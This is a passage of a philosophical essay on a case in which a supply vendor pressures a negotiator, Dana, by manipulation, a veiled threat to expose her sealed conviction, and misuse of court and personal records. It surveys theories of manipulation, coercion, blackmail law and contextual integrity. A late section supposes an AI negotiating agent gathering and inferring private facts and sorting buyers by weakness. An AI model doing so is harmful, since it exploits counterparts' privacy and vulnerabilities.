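It is hard to decide which reasons matter. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers distinguish several kinds, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones. Dana has reason to hold out for $800,000 as a buyer, but as a mother with a hearing in the morning she also has reason to be in bed by midnight. If she signs at $885,700 and sleeps well, she has responded badly to the first reason but sensibly to the second.

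In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that manipulation need not damage anyone's reasoning. In his "Trust Me" case, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months' time, and until then he works to win her trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can easily check. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She has good reason for everything she came to believe and do, but if she later learned of his plan from his journal, she could reasonably say that he had been manipulating her all along. Gorin thinks Mills and Noggle both miss cases like this. Mills observed that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", and Gorin adds that a person who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better than bad ones.

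Gorin's argument casts some doubt even on the open offer to close by Wednesday. The offer gives Dana a good reason to accept, and on the earlier figures it leaves her $7,500 better off. But if the vendor would just as readily have lied to her, and told the truth only because it was more effective, his argument suggests the vendor may still be manipulating her. She may not mind, since the offer is good for her whatever the vendor's motives.

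The philosopher Michael Klenk bases his definition of manipulation on this kind of indifference, which he calls carelessness in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (Klenk, 2021). In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022), he explains that a manipulator chooses a method because it is effective, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. He compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talking without caring what is true, as distinct from lying. Shakespeare's Iago plans Othello's downfall with great care, but he cares about Othello's reasons only as a way to get the behaviour he wants. Klenk adds that even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, and Othello's belief therefore true, Othello could still have complained about how Iago led him to it.

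On Klenk's definition, a vendor manipulates Dana if it speaks gently to her because it has tried several tones on earlier buyers and found that worried parents sign sooner this way, even if the tone happens to suit her. It also manipulates her if it chooses Thursday night because tired people concede more. The definition may be too broad, since people also dress up for job interviews because it works, without aiming to reveal reasons to the interviewer.

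### Pressure, weakness and mistakes

Nagging and deadlines seem to work by pressure. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, though it would have been awkward. They place manipulation in the range between persuasion and coercion, where this case falls.

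The Thursday-night offer puts Dana under pressure of this sort, but the gentle tone does not. A trick that relies purely on misdirection applies no pressure either, and according to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. The greater problem is that nearly everything in bargaining applies pressure. A rival bid or a price rise at the end of the month makes it costly to refuse. If pressure short of coercion counted as manipulation, nearly every negotiator would be a manipulator.

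Rudinow's account is more selective. He defines manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and he counts pressure only when the persuader aims it at a weakness they expect will leave the target unable to resist. A price rise at the end of the month would affect any buyer, but the vendor has aimed the Thursday-night offer at Dana's anxiety about the hearing. Concern for a sick child is not a defect, but Rudinow requires only a "supposed" weakness, so tailoring counts as manipulation if the vendor sees Dana's concern for her son as a weakness to exploit.

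Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, discusses Rudinow's example of a man who stands at a fork in the road and sends drivers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead. The man deceives the drivers, but Todd doubts that he manipulates them. Todd suspects that this is because the trick uses no special knowledge of a driver's situation or psychology and would work on anyone who trusts directions. If Todd is right, looking Dana up is part of what turns a sales technique into manipulation. But special knowledge can't be sufficient for manipulation, because a tactful act such as moving the Friday meeting requires it too.

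Rudinow's definition covers both deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses, but it doesn't explain why the two belong together. Noggle proposed an answer, which the encyclopedia calls the Mistake Account, in a 2025 book. A trickster gets people to make a mistake in what they believe or feel. Someone who applies manipulative pressure gets them to make a different kind of mistake, acting against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. If Dana thinks at eleven at night that the price is too high and that she ought to sleep on it, but signs just to get it over with, she has made this second kind of mistake and the vendor has manipulated her.

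Suppose instead that she thinks it over calmly and decides that a night's rest is worth the extra money. She has then made no mistake of this kind, although the vendor has done the same thing. Cohen disputes the claim that manipulative pressure works through akrasia. Nagging provides one reason to doubt it, since a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may be making a sensible trade.

Cohen's own solution is to stop looking for conditions that every case of manipulation must meet. He thinks manipulation comes in degrees and treats it as a cluster concept, held together by resemblance to the standard examples and by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor suits a vendor that works through a list of tones known to succeed with parents, but not one that speaks softly out of sympathy. The drawback is that the concept has no boundary, so Dana and the vendor could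 agree about every feature of a tactic and still disagree about whether to call it manipulation, and the theory could not settle the matter.

### Why it is wrong, when it is

Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the Thursday-night offer works, the hospital group pays too much, so a complaint about harm is mostly the group's. Dana seems to have a complaint of her own. People also often object to manipulation that benefits them. According to the encyclopedia, hardly anyone argues that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does.

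Many philosophers appeal to autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life by her own decisions, to explain why manipulation is wrong. Sarah Buss (2005) doubts this explanation because manipulators leave the choice with the other person and usually depend on her making it. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would refuse all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. A defender of the autonomy view can reply that false beliefs and pressure reduce people's control over whether they achieve what they want.

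The encyclopedia adds the case of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, yet it would have been better if he had found another way. The defender can say that he briefly undermined her autonomy to protect it in the long run. The vendor does not have this excuse, because Dana wanted to choose with a clear head and the vendor arranged for her not to.

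A third explanation is that the manipulator fails to treat the other person as someone who can reason. Noggle holds that the aims of any rational and moral agent include true beliefs and fitting emotions, so anyone who deliberately works against these aims treats the agent as less than a person. Renzo says that the manipulator takes over the other person's capacity to reason and uses it for ends she has not chosen. He applies this to well-meaning manipulators too, because they impose on her their own aim of making her happy.

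This view explains Dana's complaint better than harm does, since it doesn't depend on who pays. It also explains why she might feel insulted to learn how the vendor chose its moment, even if the final price was fair. The idea comes from Kant. Critics worry that if respecting people means treating them as Kant's coldly intellectual reasoners, it would rule out all appeals to feeling. Noggle's version avoids this problem because it treats appropriate emotion as part of good judgement.

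Noggle also considers whether we have an implicit agreement not to manipulate each other, as some philosophers think we have an agreement not to lie. He thinks friends do, but he doubts that strangers do, because an agreement has to be enforceable and manipulation is hard to detect. In a negotiation between strangers, the objection to non-deceptive manipulation would therefore have to rest on disrespect rather than a broken agreement.

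*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) presents a welfarist objection alongside the Kantian one, concerning how well people's lives go. People usually know more about their own situation than outsiders do, so a manipulator who replaces their choices with his own is likely to choose worse. Dana knows what the hospitals need and what else they could do with the money, and the vendor has little reason to care about either.

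Gibert (2023) argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. She disagrees with philosophers who try to explain the wrong without mentioning any other wrong. Dana may well have a right that strangers stay out of her sealed record, but it is less obvious that she has a right not to receive a supply offer at eleven at night. A critic of the offer who accepts Gibert's theory has to find a right that the offer infringes, and needs reasons to believe in that right other than a dislike of the tactic.

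### Always wrong, outweighed or excused

Suppose that a hospital will run out of a vital product within days, and that Dana is so upset about her son that she is about to break off the talks. The vendor's representative flatters her to keep her at the table. Philosophers could judge this in three ways:

- If manipulation is always wrong, the flattery is wrong however much the patients need the product. Few philosophers go this far, because it would also forbid an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.
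- If manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs it (*pro tanto* wrong), the patients' need may justify the flattery. The representative still had a moral reason to try a plain explanation first.
- If manipulation is presumed wrong unless the presumption is defeated (*prima facie* wrong), the emergency may mean that the flattery isn't wrong at all. She would then have no moral reason to prefer another method.

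Marcia Baron's view, which makes an exception for games, combines the last two views. Where the presumption against manipulation holds, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong. Gorin also denies that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong. He describes a doctor who frames information so that a severely depressed patient will make the decision she would endorse if she were well. Cohen goes further and rejects the claim that manipulation as such is *pro tanto* wrong.

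In the ordinary version of the Thursday-night offer, no patients are at risk and the vendor only wants a better price, which is unlikely to outweigh the wrong of manipulating Dana. The offer's best defence would be that the presumption against manipulation doesn't hold in business, just as it doesn't hold in a game. Whether that is true here again depends on what Dana agreed to when she sat down to bargain.

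### Questions for a doubtful case

In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. One can similarly ask whether a tactic would still work if the persuader explained it to the negotiator. The open offer to close early would, because the explanation is part of the offer. The Thursday-night offer might not, because Dana could decide to wait until after the hearing once she knew why it had come so late.

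The other accounts supply further questions:

- Does the persuader believe what it is telling her, and does it think the feeling it appeals to fits the facts?
- Does the personal fact bear on this decision, and if so, did the persuader arrange for it to?
- Is the persuader relying on her to think less clearly, or to act against her own judgement?
- Is it aiming at something it regards as a weakness of hers?
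- Does it care whether she has a good reason to agree, or only whether she agrees?

The answers often point the same way. When they don't, the accounts give conflicting verdicts:

| What the vendor does | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Dana that it chose Thursday night because she would be tired | Renzo, Rudinow | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum |
| Uses a tone it thinks right for her, but only because that tone closes deals | Klenk | Noggle (1996) |
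| Sincerely but wrongly believes that a shortage is coming, and frightens her about it | Hanna | Noggle (1996), Mills |
| Gives her weeks of sound advice so that she will believe a later lie | Gorin | Mills |

Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes it matters less how we define manipulation than which specific feature of the influence made someone complain, and whether influence of that sort is a problem. If the vendor admits why it chose Thursday night, Dana can object that it took advantage of her exhaustion without having to prove that this was manipulation.

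An objection to bad influence on the negotiator's judgement doesn't apply to the vendor's threat to reveal her conviction, because she could be well rested, understand the threat exactly, weigh her options perfectly and still decide to sign.

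## The view that the wrong lies in the threat

Before the vendor threatened to reveal Dana's conviction, she would have lost only the deal by turning down the price. Now she may also lose a job or a custody case. Anyone who thinks the wrong lies in this change has to explain which changes to a person's choices are wrong, because negotiators change each other's choices all the time. A vendor that says it will sell to someone else unless she pays $850,000 also attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusing.

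### Threats, offers and warnings

Most philosophers who write about coercion start from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. As Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Whether someone is worse off depends on a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. He distinguished a statistical baseline, which is what people would normally expect to happen, from a moral baseline, which is what morality requires to happen.

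Suppose Dana refuses to pay $850,000, and the vendor's representative remarks that it would be a pity if her old conviction came up. Normally, a buyer who refuses a price gets another price or goes elsewhere, and her sealed record stays sealed. Morality also requires the vendor to keep quiet about a record it had no right to see. If the representative means that refusing will lead to disclosure, the remark is a threat, because Dana would end up worse off than she normally would and worse off than if the vendor did what morality requires.

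The two baselines can also give opposite answers. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. Compared with a normal morning this is an offer, but compared with what morality requires it is a threat. Nozick chose the baseline that the recipient would prefer, so he counted it as a threat. By the same reasoning, a vendor that has spent months spreading gossip about Dana makes a threat when it proposes to stop if she signs.

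Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as a baseline at all. His example, in a university course handout called *Coercion* (2026), is a merchant who raises his prices. Customers are worse off than they were last week, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which roughly means asking how the customer would fare without the merchant's part in events. Without the vendor, Dana would have no supplies from it and her record would still be sealed. A higher price is therefore only a poorer offer, but disclosing her conviction would leave her worse off than if she had never met the vendor.

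Warnings are harder to separate from threats because they also tell someone about a bad consequence. The course's earlier handout on Nozick, also called *Coercion* (2026), discusses an employer who announces that the business will close if its workers vote for a union. If the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to deter them from voting for it, the announcement is a threat. If the employer would close after a union win anyway and only wants the workers to know, it is a warning. People disagree about an employer who would close anyway but announces it to influence the vote.

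A vendor's representative might similarly claim to be warning Dana. That would be true if the vendor were going to report the conviction whatever happened, perhaps because its compliance department checks everyone it deals with. But the representative could not then promise silence in return for a signature, so making that offer implies that the disclosure depends on whether Dana signs.

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, applies a similar distinction to blackmail. He treats contrived blackmail threats as always coercive, but argues that uncontrived ones benefit the two people who make the deal and harm third parties. A journalist who was going to publish a story about Dana anyway, and accepts money to drop it, seems to fit the second description, because Dana may be glad to pay but readers lose the story.

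### Wertheimer's two tests

In *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, Alan Wertheimer (1983) says that pressure makes a person's agreement involuntary only if it is strong enough to compel her and it is wrong to compel her in that way. He insists that the two tests are independent, because it would be circular to call a proposal wrong merely because it compels someone.

Wertheimer gives the example of a patient who sues for $1,000,000 over malpractice. The defendant offers $200,000 and threatens a long trial if the patient refuses. The patient is afraid of losing and feels there is no choice but to accept. Wertheimer counts the settlement as voluntary, however strong the pressure, because the defendant's proposal is not wrong.

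The threat to reveal Dana's conviction clearly fails the moral test, but it is less certain that the threat compels her. Wertheimer cites *Kaplan v. Kaplan*, in which a husband signed property over to his wife and later claimed duress because she had threatened to publicise his affairs. The court was willing to assume that her threat was wrongful, but it didn't accept that the prospect of personal embarrassment had controlled his will. Dana could answer that she has more to lose than embarrassment, because a conviction that surfaces in the week of a custody hearing might affect where her son lives.

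On Wertheimer's account, the vendor could wrong Dana by threatening her even if her agreement still counted as voluntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue. Kiener makes a related point with a threat to break someone's windows. The threat may be a wrongful interference but too minor to invalidate a contract, and it certainly wouldn't excuse a killing by the person threatened.

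Defenders of non-moralised accounts reply that we can recognise coercion without first deciding who is in the right. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman just as a robber coerces a victim. Joel Feinberg explained coercion in terms of how harmful the coerced person finds the alternatives and how much pressure she feels. He accepted that an offer can coerce too, as when a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him.

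If coercion is wrongful by definition, calling the threat against Dana coercive cannot explain why it is wrong. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence creates the same difficulty. White describes two explanations philosophers have given for why coercion is wrong. One is that it interferes with a person's autonomous choice, and the other is that it brings her to pursue an end she sees no good reason to pursue apart from the threat. The second fits Dana well, since nothing about the supplies gives her a reason to pay the extra $30,000 that the threat added on the earlier figures.

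### The puzzle of blackmail

The sealed record makes Dana's case too easy, since the vendor has no right to reveal what is in it. Suppose instead that the vendor found the conviction in an old newspaper in a public library. The puzzle then runs as follows:

1. The vendor may lawfully tell the hospital group what the newspaper reported.
2. The vendor may lawfully keep the report to itself.
3. The vendor may lawfully ask Dana for more money.
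4. If the vendor asks for more money in return for keeping quiet, it commits blackmail.

It isn't obvious why blackmail should be a crime when each of its parts is lawful. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (Westen, 2012) describes a conflict between intuition and reasoning. Most people feel sure that it should be a crime to demand money from a celebrity for keeping quiet about her adultery. But if it is lawful to sell the information, it is hard to see why one may not sell it to her, and she might even prefer to have the chance to buy it. James Lindgren, a law professor, wrote in 1984 that blackmail was unique among major crimes because nobody had yet worked out why it should be illegal.

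### Bargaining with someone else's leverage

Lindgren's own answer starts from the number of people involved. The philosopher John Danaher explains on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), that blackmail over information involves a blackmailer, a victim and a third party. The victim gains something from the third party as long as the secret is safe. An adulterer, for example, keeps a stable marriage while the spouse doesn't know. The blackmailer then profits by suppressing the third party's actual or potential interest.

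In Dana's case, the hospital group might have an interest in knowing that its negotiator has a fraud conviction, and so might the family court. The vendor has no complaint of its own about the old offence. It is using what the hospital group and the court might do to Dana to get money for itself, and if she pays, neither learns of the conviction. This explains why a patient may threaten to sue a doctor for malpractice, since that claim is the patient's own, but may not demand money for hiding the malpractice from the doctor's other patients.

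The answer works less well if the conviction was for a teenage prank and nobody has a legitimate interest in it. Lindgren can say that a potential interest is enough, but then it is hard to say what would not count. His account also makes the third party central, when most people would think of Dana as the victim. *Testing Competing Theories* (Robinson, 2013) compared theories of blackmail with the judgements of ordinary people, who located the wrong more in harm to the person threatened than in harm to a third party or to society. Lindgren therefore can't claim to be describing the common view, though his account could still be right, since ordinary people may be mistaken about why they object.

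### Feinberg's answer

In his 1988 book *Harmless Wrongdoing*, Feinberg tried to remove the puzzle by questioning whether the blackmailer was free either to speak or to stay silent. If the secret is a serious crime that the authorities don't know about, the person who discovers it ought to report it and not sell his silence. If it is an embarrassing fact that concerns nobody else, he ought to keep it to himself without charging for it.

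Dana's conviction belongs in the second category. She has already been through the courts, so the vendor has nothing to report, and if the offence has no bearing on her work, the vendor should leave it alone. The law may not require this when the facts are in an old newspaper, but on Feinberg's approach that is a reason to reconsider the law on disclosure.

Some secrets fall between the two. Many people think that a friend who learns of an affair may either tell the spouse or stay out of it. If the friend then asks for money to keep quiet, Feinberg has to find a duty that most people didn't think was there. A recent conviction for fraud creates the same problem in Dana's case, since a supplier seems to be permitted, but perhaps not obliged, to tell her employer about it.

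### Berman and the blackmailer's reasons

Mitchell Berman's answer handles these cases better because it allows disclosure to be right in some cases and wrong in others. *Meta-Blackmail and the Evidentiary Theory* (Berman, 2006) distinguishes a type of act from a particular instance of it. Revealing an affair may be permissible in general, because a person could have good reasons to do it, but a particular person may still act wrongly in revealing a particular affair. If so, his threat to reveal it is a threat to do something wrong, which makes it coercive.

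Berman (2010) calls this the evidentiary theory because the demand for money is evidence of the blackmailer's reasons. He applies it first to what he treats as the central case, a threat to reveal a man's infidelities to his wife unless he pays. A blackmailer who believed that the wife deserved to know would presumably tell her. If the blackmailer would keep quiet for $10,000, he probably doesn't care much about what she deserves.

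The same reasoning applies to the vendor. A supplier worried about fraud would tell the hospital group about the conviction, and would be at least as worried after Dana agreed to overpay. The vendor's offer to forget the matter for a higher price gives Dana good reason to think it would reveal the conviction only to hurt her or to make its next threat more believable.

The evidence can mislead, though. A representative might sincerely think that the hospital group ought to know and still be tempted to stay silent by a large enough commission. Her disclosure would then have been well meant, so Berman's argument applies less to her, although her offer to stay silent looks corrupt for a different reason. In *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail*, Lamond traces the puzzle to the law, which rarely considers people's motives, while the puzzling cases depend on them. He holds that threats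 are presumptively impermissible but often justified, so anyone who makes one needs a justification. Robinson's evidence gives Berman some support, because ordinary people also seemed to object to the blackmailer's bad faith or improper motives.

### Should blackmail be legal?

The economist Walter Block accepts the steps of the puzzle and concludes that the law is wrong. Dominiak and Wysocki (2025) explain in *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail* that libertarians such as Block and Murray Rothbard see no paradox, because they think blackmail is legitimate or at least should be legal. In their view, the blackmailer threatens only to do what he has a right to do. He uses no force and takes nobody's property, and the other person can turn him down.

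Block's view would not protect a vendor that broke into a computer to read the sealed record, since the vendor could be held responsible for the break-in separately. If the vendor learned of the conviction from the library, Block would say it has given Dana an extra option, because it could have exposed her without offering a deal, and she may prefer to pay.

This argument depends on comparing the proposal with immediate exposure, which seems the wrong comparison for Dana. Exposing her would earn the vendor no money and may damage its relationship with a customer. If the vendor couldn't sell its silence, it would usually have no reason to mention the conviction, and might never have gone to the library. On the subtraction baseline, then, she is worse off. Legal blackmail would also reward people for uncovering secrets only to keep them hidden, which takes work and produces nothing. In a libertarian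 journal, Dominiak and Wysocki criticise the theory of coercion behind Block's conclusion.

Block's argument does count against the view that the vendor's threat is wrong merely because it is unpleasant. Many lawful proposals are unpleasant, including most final offers.

### Threats that belong to the bargain

In an example from Kiener's entry, an employer may tell an employee to do her duties or lose her job, but may not tell her to sleep with him or lose her job. He threatens the same thing both times, so the difference has to lie in how the threat relates to the demand. Some philosophers therefore hold that a threat to do something legitimate becomes illegitimate when the person making it unduly ties it to what he wants. In another of Kiener's examples, someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial.

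The vendor might make several threats during its dealings with the hospital group:

| What the vendor threatens to do | What it demands | How the two are connected |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the stock to another hospital | $850,000 for the stock | The stock is what they are bargaining over |
| Sue over last year's unpaid invoice | Payment of the invoice | A court would decide whether the money is due |
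| Sue over last year's unpaid invoice | Better terms on the new contract | The claim is genuine, but the demand is for something else |
| Report stolen samples to the police | Return of the samples | Both concern the same wrong |
| Tell Dana's employer about her conviction | $850,000 for the stock | There is no connection |

The first two are ordinary bargaining, even if Dana's hearing makes a delay harder for her to bear. The third shows that a threat can be unrelated to the deal without being wrong. Companies often settle old claims as part of new deals, and few people would object if the vendor offered to drop its invoice for a better price. If a hospital group threatened to move its laundry contract away from the vendor's sister company, that would also be unrelated to the deal, but it would look like normal commercial pressure.

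The invoice and the laundry contract belong to the parties using them, so the vendor is free to pursue the invoice or forgive it. The stolen samples are different because the public has an interest in prosecuting theft. A vendor that agreed to say nothing to the police in return for a new contract would be trading away something that wasn't its own. Lindgren's account therefore helps to explain when the lack of a connection matters, since a negotiator has more freedom with her own claims and business than with somebody else's power to punish.

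### How the law draws the line

Under English law, whether a demand is blackmail depends largely on the beliefs of the person making it. Section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* defines blackmail as an "unwarranted demand with menaces", made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. The demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper means of reinforcing it. The maximum sentence is fourteen years.

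The vendor's representative might honestly believe that $850,000 is a fair price, which would help her meet the first condition. She would also have to believe that threatening to expose a sealed record is a proper way to get it, and it is hard to imagine her claiming that in court. The conditions are separate, so even a person who is owed money can commit blackmail by making a threat he knows is improper.

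The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for US state legislatures, says that a person commits theft by extortion if he obtains property by making one of several listed threats, such as to accuse someone of a crime or expose a damaging secret. He has a defence if he honestly claimed the property as restitution for harm done in the matter that the accusation or exposure concerns, or as payment for property or lawful services. A shopkeeper who threatens to report a thief unless the thief pays for the goods could use this defence. The vendor could not, because nobody owes it $850,000 for stock it hasn't sold yet.

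A separate offence of criminal coercion covers threats that restrict someone's freedom of action. A person has a defence if they believe the accusation or secret to be true and want only to make the other behave in a way reasonably related to it. The defence would cover someone who tells a colleague to stop stealing or face exposure, but not someone who tells Dana to sign a supply contract or have an old conviction exposed.

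Lawyers often discover possible crimes while handling civil disputes. In a 1992 opinion, the American Bar Association's ethics committee said that a lawyer may raise the possibility of criminal charges to gain relief for a client. The criminal matter must be related to the civil claim, the lawyer must have a well-founded belief that the law and the facts support both, and the lawyer must not try to influence the criminal process improperly or suggest that they can. Some states forbid such threats altogether. Even under the committee's standard, a lawyer could not use Dana's old conviction, because it has nothing to do with medical supplies.

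These rules decide whether the person making the threat has done wrong, while contract law has to decide what happens to the agreement. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council in London, Armstrong had used death threats to get Barton to sign a deal that paid Armstrong to leave a company. Barton might well have signed anyway for business reasons, but the court let him escape the agreement because it was enough that the threats were one of his reasons for signing, even if they weren't the main one.

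Suppose Dana is buying for herself and was already inclined to pay $830,000 when the vendor brought up her conviction. If the vendor had threatened her life, she could argue, as Barton did, that the threat contributed to her decision. Courts are less consistent about threats to reputation, as *Kaplan* shows. English judges sometimes find duress even when the threatened act is lawful, as with blackmail, but they are reluctant to do so between businesses. In *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long*, one side refused to complete a share deal unless the other changed a guarantee. The Privy Council called this commercial pressure and upheld the new guarantee.

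### When nobody says it aloud

The vendor's representative said that it would be a pity if the conviction came up. She never said that she would reveal anything, and she could claim to have been expressing sympathy if Dana complained.

The representative's vagueness gives her little protection in English law. *The Law of Blackmail*, an online legal guide, cites the 1955 case of *R v Collister and Warhurst* for the point that a demand may be express or implied. *Blackmail*, a criminal barrister's guide, adds that context alone can show that someone is making a demand. Hinting that somebody else would leak the record doesn't help her either, because under the *Theft Act* the menaces need not relate to her own actions.

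In coercion theory, a veiled threat has to be clear to the person who hears it. Nozick's conditions for coercion, as given in the handout, include that the person knows she has been threatened and complies partly to avoid the threatened consequence. If Dana misses the hint and signs because she likes the price, the vendor hasn't coerced her. The representative needs Dana to understand the threat while leaving everyone else in doubt. The representative doesn't need to mean it, since a successful bluff also coerces.

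Dana may also hear a threat where none is intended. A representative who says she hopes Friday's hearing goes well may be trying to be kind, but Dana, who knows the vendor has been reading about her, may take it as a hint. On Nozick's account this isn't a threat, because the representative has no plan to make things worse for Dana if she refuses, but Dana may still sign out of fear.

The circumstances can help her tell the difference. A remark about a sealed conviction is more suspicious than one about a public hearing, and more suspicious still if it comes just after she has refused a price. What the representative says next also matters. A representative who has been misunderstood can tell Dana that the vendor will keep the matter private whether or not she signs. If the representative avoids saying this, or says it only after Dana has agreed to pay, she has good reason to think that the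 vendor's silence depends on her accepting the price.

If the vendor reads the sealed record and never mentions it to anyone, there is no threat, even a veiled one, and Dana has the same choices as before, but she would probably still be angry if she found out.

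## The view that the wrong lies in taking information out of its setting

The privacy theory of contextual integrity can explain why Dana would object to the vendor reading her sealed record even if the vendor never used the information. The record belonged in a court file, and a supplier of medical goods now has it.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) tied privacy to the norms of particular settings, such as a hospital, a school or a friendship. People respect privacy when they pass on information as those norms allow. Nissenbaum also co-wrote the account of manipulation as hidden influence, but the two ideas are separate, because a vendor can take information out of its setting without influencing anybody.

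### Five questions about a flow of information

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, distinguishes privacy from secrecy. Tenants show landlords evidence of their finances without losing any privacy, because everyone expects the information to move that way. People would be angry, however, if a good friend told others about the trouble in their marriage. To judge whether a flow of information is appropriate, she asks who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. The terms might be that the person consents, the recipient keeps the information confidential, or the law requires disclosure.

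Her questions give these answers for the three facts about Dana:

| | Custody docket | Post about her son | Sealed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The family court | Dana | The court that sealed it |
| Expected recipients | The parties, their lawyers and the public | Friends and relatives | A few officials |
| Subject | Dana, the other parent and the child | Her son | Dana |
| Type | Family and legal | Health | Criminal history |
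| Terms | Anyone may look, so that the public can watch the courts | Readers will offer sympathy or help | Nobody else may see it |

The sealed record is the simplest case. The vendor should not have received it, and whoever supplied it broke the terms, so the disclosure was wrong whatever the vendor later plans to do with it.

The post is a less clear case. Strangers may be able to open it, but Dana wrote it for people who would ask how her son was doing. It is also about him, and he didn't decide to publish it. Even if Dana had been careless with her own privacy, that would not settle what a supplier may do with facts about her child.

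Nissenbaum treats a departure from the usual norms as a violation only at first sight, since a new practice may be better than the old one. She then compares the interests of the people affected, wider values such as fairness and freedom, and finally the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. Similarly, a parent in family court who expected business counterparts to follow her case might accept a poor custody arrangement to avoid a hearing, and the vendor's $75,000 would not make up for that.

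### Why "public" does not mean free for any use

The vendor can say that it read only a public docket. Nissenbaum replies that this treats different flows of information as if they were the same. When court files were on paper, a stranger had to go to the courthouse and ask for one. Once they are online, a company can copy thousands and search them by name. The facts about Dana's hearing are the same, but the recipients and the terms on which they receive them have changed. Nissenbaum makes the same point with a supermarket example, in which ten shoppers who glance into your trolley on ten different days learn much less than one company that records every visit.

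She also cites evidence that people have strong privacy expectations about facts in public records, such as whether someone voted in the last election. Martin and Nissenbaum (2015), in *Measuring Privacy*, found that how sensitive people consider information depends heavily on the situation and on how the information is used. What people expect can differ from what they are entitled to, but these findings make it hard to claim that everyone regards public facts as free for anyone to use.

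The vendor's best reply is that open courts exist so that anyone may read the record. IAPP's *Assessing public information in the digital age* (2012) mentions legal scholars and investigative journalists among those who rely on court records. If clerks could ask readers for their reasons, they could turn away a reporter whom the judge disliked. The docket may therefore be open to anyone for any reason, in which case the vendor has kept to its terms.

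A defender of contextual integrity can accept this and still object to how the vendor used the information. Courts open their files so that the public can watch the judges, but the vendor used them to learn about Dana. Similarly, we can let everyone read obituaries and still think badly of a salesman who uses them to find widows. The open-courts reply is a good argument against forbidding people to read the docket, but it doesn't show that they may use what they find however they like.

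### Whose norms count

Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, doubts that a court could apply the theory reliably, because judges would first have to decide which setting they were dealing with. Dana would say that her hearing belongs to the family court, while the vendor would say that it is in a commercial negotiation, where people look each other up. In Diamantis's example, Nissenbaum compares people who search the web with readers in a library, but Google might describe them as its customers, or as a product it offers to advertisers. Diamantis suspects that all these descriptions are accurate in a way.

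Judges would then have to weigh freedom, security, efficiency and other values that the theory doesn't rank. Diamantis expects companies with money and patience to win most of these arguments. Each victory would make the next one easier, because a practice that courts allow can become normal. If every supplier searched the dockets, a future negotiator in Dana's position would struggle to argue that the search was unexpected.

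Nissenbaum anticipates part of this objection. She admits that some norms may survive only because they suit powerful people, and hopes that examining a setting's purposes will expose them. Diamantis is predicting how litigation would go, and he doesn't claim that any rival theory of privacy would do better. Someone who criticizes the vendor on ethical grounds doesn't need to consider who can afford the better lawyer, but she still has to explain why the family court's norms should apply when the information is used in a sales meeting.

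### How an AI agent comes to hold such facts

An AI agent (a language model with tools and a goal) could learn about Dana by searching public records or buying profiles from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. It could also infer facts from what she writes, or get them from an AI agent on her side. Nissenbaum describes how companies buy, swap and sell data, or acquire it by taking over the firm that holds it. By the time a fact reaches the vendor's agent, it may carry no sign of the setting it came from.

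Inference raises a further difficulty. In the early 2010s, the retailer Target analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers knew that Target kept a record of what they bought, but were shocked that it could work out a pregnancy from it. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold the purchase data, they may also hold whatever they can infer from it. Nissenbaum thinks an inferred fact should instead follow the norms for its own type of information, so a heart condition inferred from fitness data is still medical information. If the vendor's agent guesses that Dana's son is ill because her emails keep mentioning hospital parking, it has learned something about a child's health, even though every email was about scheduling.

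Even this rule does not cover some inferences. A machine-learning system can sort people by their weaknesses without using any concept a person would recognise. It might find that buyers who send short replies late at night settle quickly, without representing the fact that one of them has a custody hearing. Nissenbaum concedes that raw signals such as mouse clicks and location coordinates seem to have no meaning of their own, and so fall outside the norms her theory relies on.

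### How much an agent gives away

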